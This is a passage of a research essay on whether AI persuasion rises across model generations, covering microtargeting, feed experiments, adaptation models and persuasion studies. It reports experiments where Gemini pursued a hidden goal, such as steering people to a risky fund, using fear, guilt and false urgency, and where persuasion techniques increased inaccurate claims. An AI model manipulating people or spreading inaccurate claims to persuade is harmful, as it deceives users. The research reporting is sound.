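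Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, and so did people inside and outside swing states. Microtargeting can therefore add little, because sending different messages to different people helps only if they respond differently. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) argues, however, that research on digital platforms focuses too much on averages. It cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but affected particular groups differently.

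In 2023, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues directly measured the gain from targeting. They tested many messages on different kinds of people, then gave new participants the message that a statistical model predicted would work best on someone like them. They compared the result with giving everyone the single best message or a random one. When all the messages argued for the same policy, targeting had an average advantage of 70% or more, but mainly for one of the two policies they tried. The advantage was smaller when the model had to choose which policy to talk about. A co-author, David Rand, told MIT News that targeting on one attribute worked as well as targeting on several. MIT Sloan reports that if a campaign already knew someone's ideology, for instance, adding their age and moral values brought no further benefit. AI-written messages show no larger gain from tailoring. In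 *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, targeted messages from GPT-4 moved people by 4.83 points and untargeted ones by 6.20, a difference that chance could explain.

Testing messages before using them seems more dependable than targeting them. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) draws on the complete archive of tests that American campaigns ran on the platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The archive covers 146 experiments, 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns, and more than 500,000 respondents. Because it is complete, selective publication cannot distort it. The advertisements varied somewhat in persuasiveness, and common theories of persuasion poorly predicted which would do best.

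A campaign can therefore gain from choosing well even if its writers never improve. Suppose it has five finished advertisements that would win over 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 voters in every hundred who see them. Picking one at random wins 1.4 on average, while a test that identifies the best one wins 3. Reliable tests are expensive, though. If opinion is evenly divided and each group has *n* people, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

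standard error = √(0.5 ÷ *n*)

With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, more than the difference between the best two advertisements in the example. Reducing it to half a point takes 20,000 people in each group. Researchers can get more precise estimates by adjusting for characteristics such as party, but large samples still help, and so does a large budget for showing the winning advertisement. Testing can therefore increase the influence of money in elections, a conclusion PoliSciData also draws from the study by Hewitt and colleagues.

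### How a recommender system learns

A recommender system is software that chooses which items each user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond. When someone opens a social media feed, the system first narrows millions of posts to perhaps a thousand or so candidates. For each candidate it estimates the probability of several responses, such as a like or a reply. It combines the estimates into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top:

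score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

In 2023 Twitter, now called X, published the weights it used for ranking posts, including 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.185 from those two terms. A post with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply would score 0.425 and rank higher, even if the replies were angry.

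The system records what the user does next, and engineers retrain it on those records. Each round of data makes its predictions more accurate, at least for the kinds of post it has been showing. This feedback loop works without a copywriter or pollster and runs continuously on the behaviour of millions of people.

Platforms also changed what they were predicting. YouTube at first favoured videos that got many clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. It later added surveys asking viewers whether a video had been worth their time. By 2018, recommendations accounted for more than 70% of watch time, according to YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan.

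Facebook decided in 2018 to favour posts that started conversations between people. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported from internal documents that political parties in Europe had told Facebook the change was pushing them towards more negative messages. Facebook's software had changed which messages did well without writing any of them. A system that only selects posts can therefore influence what people write, although more slowly than a system that writes posts itself.

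### Experiments on social media feeds

Keeping people on a platform is different from changing their minds. During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta to measure the political effects of its Facebook and Instagram feeds. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some consenting users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months, while the others kept the usual ranking (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). The experiment included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

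People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, so the ranking evidently did what its designers had optimised it to do. They also saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. But their political attitudes, knowledge and hostility towards the other party hardly differed from those of the comparison group. In a parallel experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes chosen in advance, including extremity of opinion and belief in false claims.

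Both experiments took place late in a bitter campaign, when many opinions were already firm. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced the spread of untrustworthy news, so for part of the study the comparison group was not using Facebook's normal ranking. The experiments also changed only individual users' feeds. If ranking affects politics by changing what parties and journalists produce, everyone in the study was already exposed to that effect.

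Two newer experiments on X did find political effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) ran one of them without needing the company's cooperation, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. About 1,250 volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, the extension moved such posts down the feed for some people and up for others. Seeing fewer of them made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder. The researchers compare this change to about three years of the long-term trend in these feelings in the United States.

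In a 2023 experiment, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to its ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased activity and moved some opinions in a conservative direction, for example on the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine. It had no significant effect on which party people identified with.

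Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they continued to see those accounts after the ranking was switched off. This may help explain the earlier results from Meta, because Guess and colleagues only tested the effect of switching the ranking off. If much of the ranking's effect persists after it is switched off, that test would not detect it. The studies also differed in platform, year and the political direction of the content, so the Meta results may still be accurate for Meta's platforms.

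### Selecting and composing

These systems differ from persuasive AI partly in what they were optimised for. Advertisers counted coupon replies, A/B tests usually measure clicks or revenue, and feeds predict likes, replies or watch time. Only the political tests aimed to change opinions. Improvement was easiest to show where responses were quick and easy to count, and much harder to show in sales, votes or beliefs.

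The other difference is that people wrote the messages with all of these methods. Hopkins used coupons to choose between existing advertisements, but this testing could not produce new ones. Campaigns used voter files to choose recipients, and feeds ranked users' posts.

Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, closed that gap for advertising. Meta already offered advertisers a language model that suggested new versions of their text. To improve it, the researchers collected past cases in which an advertiser had tried several texts with the same picture and the same targeting. In each pair of texts they marked the one with the higher click-through rate, meaning clicks divided by views, as the better. They used the pairs to train a reward model, a program that predicts how well a new text will do. The language model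 then wrote new texts, and training adjusted it towards those with the highest values of

predicted performance − β × drift from the original model − α × length

where β and α set how heavily the two penalties count. The drift penalty keeps the model close to its earlier way of writing, and the length penalty is there because the model tended to write too much.

From February to April 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model, AdLlama, or one that had only learned to imitate good examples. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher, which is like 32 people in every 1,000 clicking instead of 30. If the two models were equally effective, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. The researchers would have preferred to optimise for purchases, but those are too rare to give a clear signal. Advertisers could edit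 or ignore every suggestion.

| Practice | What it optimised | Who composed the message |
|---|---|---|
| Keyed coupons | Replies and cost per customer | Copywriters |
| A/B testing | Clicks, revenue, return visits | Usually the company's staff or its advertisers |
| Voter targeting and message testing | Support for a candidate or policy | Campaign staff |
| Recommender systems | Clicks, watch time, likes, replies | Other users and publishers |
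| AdLlama | Clicks | A language model, from an advertiser's draft |
| Chatbots trained to persuade | Change in attitude | A language model, during the conversation |

The last row shows the chatbots that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained for persuasion. Like Hopkins, who had to wait for the post to find out which of three advertisements worked, these systems select among messages. But they write the candidates themselves, drafting several replies and picking the best one at every turn of the conversation.

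AI is therefore not the first means of persuasion to improve after its introduction. Advertisers, campaigns and platforms were improving their methods for a century before chatbots, so premise 1 is false if a medium includes the methods people develop for using it. Their record is also a reason for caution about how persuasive AI will become. Clicks and watch time rose for decades, but the average advertisement's effect on sales did not clearly rise, and effects on political opinion were small or disputed. The only part of premise 1 that remains true is that, until language models, a person still had to write each message.

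## How adaptation works when its object keeps changing

According to Premise 2, societies adapted to print and radio because those media stayed stable. Whether stability was necessary depends on how adaptation works, which differs for a person learning to distrust a salesman, a profession adopting standards, and a legislature passing a law.

### Individual, social and legal adaptation

Individual adaptation is what each person learns, such as suspicion of unexpected offers or the habit of asking who paid for a message. It can take minutes, but everyone has to learn separately, and a habit may outlast the conditions in which it was learned. The British behavioural science consultancy BIT (2025) points out that people's early ways of using a technology can persist for a long time. Someone who decided in 2023 that chatbots were harmless, or useless on facts, may still act on that judgement several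 model generations later.

Social adaptation consists of norms, professions and reputations. A reader who can rely on a newspaper's reputation doesn't have to check every story. But a reputation can take generations to build, as it did for early printers.

Legal adaptation took more than two centuries for English copyright but only a few years for American radio. A regulator that already has the power to act can be much faster. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of the Flash Crash in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading may have contributed. Five weeks later the Securities and Exchange Commission approved circuit breakers for individual shares, which paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10%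 in the previous five.

### What people learn about persuasion

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn to cope with persuaders. Someone facing a sales pitch draws on what they know about the product, the seller and persuasion itself. The last of these, called persuasion knowledge, includes familiarity with common marketing tactics and assumptions about why marketers use them, according to *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025).

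Persuasion knowledge protects people by changing what a tactic means to them. A shop assistant's compliment is pleasant until the customer suspects it is meant to sell a jacket. In 2000 Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found that people judged a flattering sales assistant less sincere when the flattery came before the purchase than after it. People busy with another mental task were less likely to suspect a motive, so this defence requires some attention.

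Friestad and Wright expected persuasion knowledge to change over a person's lifetime and across historical periods. It can therefore keep up with a changing medium if people notice the new tactics. That may be difficult with chatbots. GPT-4o became more persuasive when researchers told it to argue from facts and evidence, and a list of facts doesn't look like a tactic to someone used to flattery and limited-time offers.

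Inoculation tries to teach people about a persuasive tactic before they meet it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. People receive a warning, a weakened version of a misleading argument, and a refutation. John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled earlier experiments in 2010 and found that inoculated people resisted later persuasion more than untreated people did, by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. That would be about 11 points on a 0 to 100 scale where ratings had a standard deviation of 25.

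Effects outside the laboratory look smaller. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported on two short videos they had shown as YouTube advertisements, one on emotionally manipulative language and one on false dilemmas. In a test with about 22,600 users, those who had seen a video were about 5% better at recognising the manipulation technique within the next day. Recognising a technique is also easier than resisting it.

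The protection fades too. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues studied a game that teaches players how misinformation works. They reported in 2021 that its effect lasted at least three months when they tested players regularly, but was no longer statistically significant after two months when they did not. The tests probably served as reminders. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on games of this kind and found that players became more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Such general suspicion leads people to reject more true claims when a source is usually right.

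### Arguing less with a machine

Believing that a persuader is a machine can make people less guarded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed their partner was a chatbot and others believed it was another participant, but in both groups a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more. They also argued back less, using fewer words such as "but" and "however" and giving fewer reasons for their own position.

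Tomaino proposes that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little chance of doing so with an AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, and many described its position as hard-coded. Arguing matters because someone who defends a view has to think of reasons for it, which strengthens the view. Three variations support this account. AI's advantage shrank when Tomaino told participants that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when participants read a message they could not answer.

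Reason reports on a debate experiment whose result agrees with Tomaino. People who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than people who believed they were debating a human. However, the participants had guessed what their opponent was, and some may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good. By contrast, PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers an experiment with 955 people in which a chatbot weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not participants recognised it as AI. The difference in topic may explain the different results. Evidence can settle a dispute about a conspiracy, whereas the best time to exercise is partly a matter of taste, so people's own counterarguments may matter more there.

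If Tomaino is right, part of AI's persuasive effect comes from what people currently believe about AI, so that part could change without a new model. Telling people that a chatbot can change its position is an easy intervention. But arguing with a chatbot is a poor way to check facts. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants challenged a language model's answers to a business case. The model argued more strongly for its original answer as the consultants pushed harder. The resulting advice was to check answers outside the chat.

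### A simple model of the adaptation lag

A small model shows how much a moving target matters. It is only an illustration, and nobody has estimated its numbers from data. Let C be a medium's capability and A be preparedness, the level of capability that people and institutions can cope with. Suppose that preparedness catches up in proportion to the gap:

growth of A per year = (C − A) ÷ τ

Here τ (tau) is the adaptation time in years. A smaller τ means faster adaptation. The gap C − A widens as capability grows and narrows as people catch up, so

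change in the gap per year = growth of C per year − gap ÷ τ

If C is fixed, only the second term remains and the gap shrinks towards zero. With τ = 5 years, 37% of the original gap is left after five years and 5% after fifteen.

If C rises steadily by r points a year, the gap settles at rτ, where gap ÷ τ equals r. With r = 2 and τ = 5, people stay 10 points behind for as long as the rise continues. They are ready for the medium as it was five years earlier.

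If C grows exponentially at rate g, preparedness eventually grows at the same rate. Then gA = (C − A) ÷ τ, so A = C ÷ (1 + gτ), and the gap as a share of C is gτ ÷ (1 + gτ). If g = 0.7 per year, capability doubles about once a year. With τ = 5 years, preparedness is then only 22% of capability, and the gap is 78%. People are only about two years behind, but capability more than quadruples in that time.

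| Path of capability | Long-run gap, τ = 5 years | Long-run gap, τ = 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | None |
| Rises by 2 points a year | 10 points | 5 points |
| Grows exponentially, g = 0.7 | 78% of C | 64% of C |
| Rises, then levels off | None | None |

Adapting twice as fast halves the gap under steady growth, but helps much less under exponential growth. Persuasive effect can't grow exponentially for long, since attitudes on a 0 to 100 scale can move by at most 100 points. Exponential growth may better describe throughput, the amount of text a persuader can produce in a given time. Whether persuasive effect levels off is a separate and disputed question.

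In the model, people keep adapting in all four cases, so premise 2 is wrong if it means that adaptation requires a stable medium. The history of radio fits this result, since Congress set up a licensing commission while transmitters were still becoming more powerful. But the premise is right that people catch up completely only if capability stops rising.

### What the model leaves out

Some defences don't depend on how capable the AI is. A circuit breaker pauses trading when the price moves, however clever the trading software is. Since the 1970s, American buyers have had three days to cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers, which helps however skilled the seller is, at least if the buyer has second thoughts in time. Looking up a chatbot's claims in an independent source similarly protects against false claims, though not against a misleading selection of true ones. Advice to look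 for flaws in the AI goes out of date sooner. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) recommends AI education and notes that some giveaways "do still exist", which implies that they may not last.

Ordinary stubbornness also protects people from persuasion, even without training. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people stayed partly anchored to their first opinions even after repeated exposure to AI-generated arguments. The same tendency would make people slower to accept a correction.

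Defenders can use AI too. The chatbot that weakened conspiracy beliefs did this, and companies can have a second AI system review the first one's answers. If a share s of each year's gain in capability goes straight into defence, the steady-growth gap settles at (1 − s)rτ, so with s = 0.5 it is 5 points instead of 10. But the help may be uneven. The elite debaters in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) still trailed the AI after coaching.

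Forgetting, by contrast, widens the gap. In the model, people keep whatever preparedness they gain, but in practice the effects of inoculation fade. If people lost a tenth of their preparedness each year, with τ = 5, the gap would settle at a third of C even if the medium never changed. New tactics could have a similar effect by making old knowledge useless. So continued improvement is one of several reasons people might remain unprepared.

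The adaptation time, τ, isn't fixed either. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that governments should build up society's ability to adapt, because controlling which systems exist becomes harder as more developers can build them. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion, meaning how widely people have access to it. Measures can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. In an election, those might be a penalty for impersonating a candidate, a fast public correction and a rerun of the vote. Society would repeatedly assess the risks, develop responses and put them into practice. τ depends partly on how long that cycle takes, and governments can shorten the cycle by preparing before a new capability arrives.

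### Does adoption set the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to including AI's capability in the model. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products from them and getting people to use those products. They argue that benefits and risks come mainly from use, so the speed of invention is not directly relevant. Use spreads slowly because people and organisations have to change how they work. American factories gained little productivity from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners reorganised them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. On this view, C should stand for capability in actual use, which rises more slowly. They also think people learn to avoid a product's risks while they learn to use it.

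AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without waiting for their hospitals, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Such surveys count anyone who uses AI at all, so they don't answer the point about working hours.

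Another of its examples is stronger evidence against the objection. In 2025 xAI released an untested update to its chatbot Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it down, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions after it returned. They were already using Grok, so they got the update without making a new decision. GPT-4o also became more persuasive under the same name. Slow adoption delays people's first use of chatbots, but it does little to protect existing users when the model changes.

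The comparison with electricity also assumes that whoever adopts the technology bears the risk. A factory owner could wait until the new layout made sense, but a voter can be exposed to AI-written messages as soon as one campaign chooses to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger on influence, since a campaign still has to reach people and hold their attention. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that their case for patience doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation and deepfakes.

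## What has made AI more persuasive from one generation to the next

Premise 3, that AI's persuasive capability rises with each model generation, is hard to test because several things often change at once between generations. The new model may be larger or post-trained differently, and researchers may test it in conversation when they tested its predecessor on single messages.

### Early comparisons and the effect of size

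In 2024 Anthropic compared several generations of its Claude models. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), Claude 3's arguments changed opinions nearly as much as human arguments did, while those of the older Claude Instant 1.2 had much less effect. Premise 3 predicts this pattern. But Claude Instant was also a compact model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from size.

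Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tried to isolate size. They took 24 models and gave the open ones, which anyone can download, the same basic post-training. The models wrote 720 messages on ten American political issues, each about 150 to 250 words long. In an experiment with 25,982 Americans, a message from a model of average size moved attitudes by 5.77 points. The effect grew with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model:

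difference in effect = 1.26 × ln(parameters of the larger model ÷ parameters of the smaller)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten adds about 2.9 points, whether the model grows from 1 billion to 10 billion or from 30 billion to 300 billion. Each further gain of that size therefore requires adding many more parameters than the last. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, probably the largest models in the experiment, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

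Larger models seem to have been more persuasive because they more reliably wrote coherent text, stayed on topic and argued for the side they were given. Once the researchers accounted for this, size made no detectable difference. The largest models already did all three every time, so they could not improve further in this way. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they had not trained any model to persuade. The version of the study published in 2025, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, limits its main finding to people who read one message once.

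Other early studies compared AI with people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven of them, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 25, that difference would be half a point. The average suggests that AI and people were about equally persuasive, but the results varied between studies far more than chance would explain.

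### Size, post-training and prompts in conversation

The British experiments behind the GPT-4o figures were much broader. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 adults, across 707 political issues, between December 2024 and May 2025. They published the results in *Science* in December 2025.

In British experiments, conversation was more persuasive than a single message. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved attitudes by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. By contrast, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interaction nor tailoring clearly improved on a generic message. If the larger British experiments are right, measured persuasion can rise just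 because researchers switch from single messages to conversations.

To study scale, Hackenburg and colleagues used the computing power spent on training, which reflects both the size of a model and the amount of text it learned from. Across all the models, ten times more computing power went with a gain of 1.59 points, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. The most advanced models at the time had an effect of about 10.6 points, so the prediction for a larger one is

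predicted effect = 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(its computing power ÷ that of the most advanced models)

The relationship is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount, 1.6 points. Ten times the computing power gives 12.2 points and a hundred times gives 13.8, while doubling it adds about half a point.

The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in post-training, yet the March 2025 version beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points in a direct test, slightly more than the gap between their separate estimates. By the formula, getting the same gain from scale would take about 160 times the computing power. The March version also beat GPT-4.5 (10.51 points) and Grok-3 (9.05 points), although training those two took an estimated five and twelve times as much computing power. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, scale had no reliable effect, so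 the formula may overstate what the next large model will gain.

In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. Selecting the most promising of several draft replies added 2.3 points to open models. Training the same models to imitate persuasive conversations added 0.3, which could be due to chance. Reply selection raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. Someone with a modest budget could therefore get a more persuasive system without waiting for a new generation of models. Proprietary models gained only 0.6 points from reply selection, perhaps because their drafts were more alike.

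A smaller experiment gave nearly the opposite result about training methods. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three stages and showed its texts to 835 Americans. After the first stage, on conspiracy material, the average attitude change was 0.103 on the study's own scale. A second stage, on examples of persuasive argument, raised it to 0.178. After a third stage, which taught the model to prefer arguments that had moved readers more, the average was only 0.185, an increase well within what chance could produce.

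One possible explanation is that the models started with different abilities. A model that has just learned to write like conspiracy websites may gain a lot from examples of ordinary argument, whereas the British models could already argue competently. The third stage also reused data from the second, so the model may have had little left to learn from it. GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text in this experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the other studies, and the researchers had not registered their plan in advance. The experiment is modest evidence that training can raise persuasiveness, and weak evidence about which method works best.

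Prompts mattered about as much as reply selection. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight prompts, and the instruction to argue from facts and evidence worked best. Two well-known techniques, moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (using sympathetic questions and personal stories), did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Personalisation, which gave the model information about the listener or trained it on such information, added less than half a point.

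| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power (predicted) | 10.6 points | 1.6 points |
| GPT-4o's newer post-training | 8.6 points | 3.5 points |
| Reply selection, open models | 7.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Reply selection, companies' own models | 9.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Personalisation | 8.5 points | 0.4 points |

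The gains from separate changes can't necessarily be added together, because two changes may work in the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation would move people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the start.

### More claims, and less accurate ones

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them state more facts, or things that sounded like facts. With the information prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their conditions, and 75% among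 companies' own models. But they randomised the prompts rather than the number of claims, and an instruction to cite evidence may also change a model's tone or how it organises an argument.

The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. A model with web access rated each claim from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. 81% of claims scored above 50, which counted as accurate. But several changes that increased persuasion lowered accuracy. Reply selection made open models 2.2 percentage points less accurate. The information prompt cut the share of accurate claims from GPT-4.5 from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Imitating persuasive conversations made open models 4.9 percentage points more accurate but no more persuasive.

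In the most persuasive combination, a model would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

False claims do not seem to make AI more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests that a model trying to state many facts runs out of reliable ones and uses weaker ones. If so, a model with better knowledge could make just as many claims with fewer errors, and the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy might shrink. Among models with identical post-training, larger ones were more accurate. But accuracy did not improve steadily from one generation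 to the next either. GPT-4.5 was less accurate than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier.

### Manipulating more without persuading more

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured how often Gemini 3 Pro used pressure and similar tactics, and separately whether it changed people's minds. The researchers ran nine experiments on public policy, investments and food supplements with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model had a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a risky fund. In one version, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics, including fear, guilt and false urgency. In the other, they instructed it not to deceive people or invent information. A comparison group read cards with one-sided information instead of talking to the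 model.

In the policy conversations, an AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies from the version instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's views and getting them to sign a petition. The instruction to manipulate did make the AI more effective on some measures in conversations about investments and supplements. People tended to change less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt and more in those that maligned opponents, although these are only correlations.

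So counting manipulative phrases is a poor way to predict how persuasive a model is. A developer could train the next generation to use fewer of them, and it might still change as many minds. The experiments tested only one model, so they can't show whether manipulation is becoming more or less common.

### Seven models against campaign advertisements

More recent models appear to persuade better than ordinary political advertising. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 Americans in all. Participants talked to a chatbot about raising the federal minimum wage to $15 or about letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. The main results compare the percentage of them who took the chatbot's side with the percentage among people who saw no political message.

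In the August 2025 experiment, chatbots raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, chatbots raised opposition by 13.6 points. The video for that issue failed to play, so the researchers used an earlier experiment to estimate its effect at 5.9 points. The videos lasted under a minute and the conversations usually ran to seven turns, so part of the chatbots' advantage may come from having more time. The comparison is still realistic if voters will talk to a chatbot for that long.

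Claude models came first in both experiments, GPT and Gemini models were in the middle, and Grok 4 was usually last. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people on average, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. This ranking doesn't match the models' general ability. In July 2025 xAI reported that Grok 4 had scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, about twice the score of OpenAI's earlier o3.

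Chen and colleagues also reused the information prompt from the British experiments, and it did not help every model. It cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0 and GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7. Claude and Grok did somewhat better with it, though mostly by amounts that chance could explain. Gemini did better with it in August and worse in November. The choice of prompt can reverse a ranking. When both models were simply told to persuade, GPT-5 was about twice as persuasive as Grok 4, but with the information prompt it was less persuasive.

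When an AI model rated the November conversations for ten persuasive strategies, citing sources and numbers had almost no link with attitude change. Urging people to act, for instance by signing a petition, had the strongest link. That may not mean the urging persuaded them, because a chatbot may suggest signing a petition only after someone has begun to change their mind. Still, the result for sources and numbers casts doubt on the idea that more facts will always make a model more persuasive.

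### Did the November models beat the August ones?

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made AI models substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is that an earlier Claude model only matched campaign advertisements in a similar experiment. Their own two experiments, run three months apart, provide less clear evidence.

The November experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 included harder tasks than the August experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, such as turning supporters of the immigration policy against it. In November the chatbot also always argued against the participant's existing view, whereas in August some people already agreed with the chatbot. These differences may explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 has slightly lower raw averages than Claude Sonnet 4, which moved 22.4% of people on immigration and 15.9% on the minimum wage.

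One way around this is to compare the other models with Grok 4, which was in both experiments. The table shows how many percentage points each developer's model was ahead of Grok 4 on the two tasks the experiments shared: arguing for the immigration policy and arguing against the higher minimum wage.

| Developer's models | Immigration, August | Immigration, November | Minimum wage, August | Minimum wage, November |
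|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 0.2 | 3.4 | −1.0 | 3.8 |

Every lead grew, which fits premise 3, but judging by the standard errors, only Claude's rise on immigration is too large to attribute easily to chance. All six changes also depend on the same Grok results, so if Grok did unusually poorly in November, that would inflate them all. The newer models were probably more persuasive, but we can't tell from these experiments by how much.

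### Why the trend is hard to plot

The models are hard to compare on one chart by release date because the studies measure different things. In August, Claude Sonnet 4 persuaded 22.4% of people to switch to its side on immigration. The same conversations moved the average answer by 0.635 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is about 16% of the scale's length. Either number could go on the chart, but they would give different impressions beside a British result of 10 points out of 100.

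Persuasiveness also depends on the issue and the country. In the 2024 experiment on single messages, the average model's effect varied across issues with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, more than the gain the British experiments predict from a tenfold increase in computing power. People were much easier to persuade on veterans' healthcare than on affirmative action. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in India mostly differed from those in Britain and the United States.

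Differences in study design can create or hide a trend between model generations. In the studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled, the earliest results tended to favour human persuaders, and the average moved towards parity between humans and AI as newer studies were added. But all five comparisons with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used single messages, while all three with Claude used conversations. When the researchers adjusted for format and topic, GPT-3 models came out more persuasive than GPT-4 models. They warn against relying on that result because twelve comparisons are too few for so many adjustments. They also suggest that the move towards parity may reflect changes in how people use the models rather than better models.

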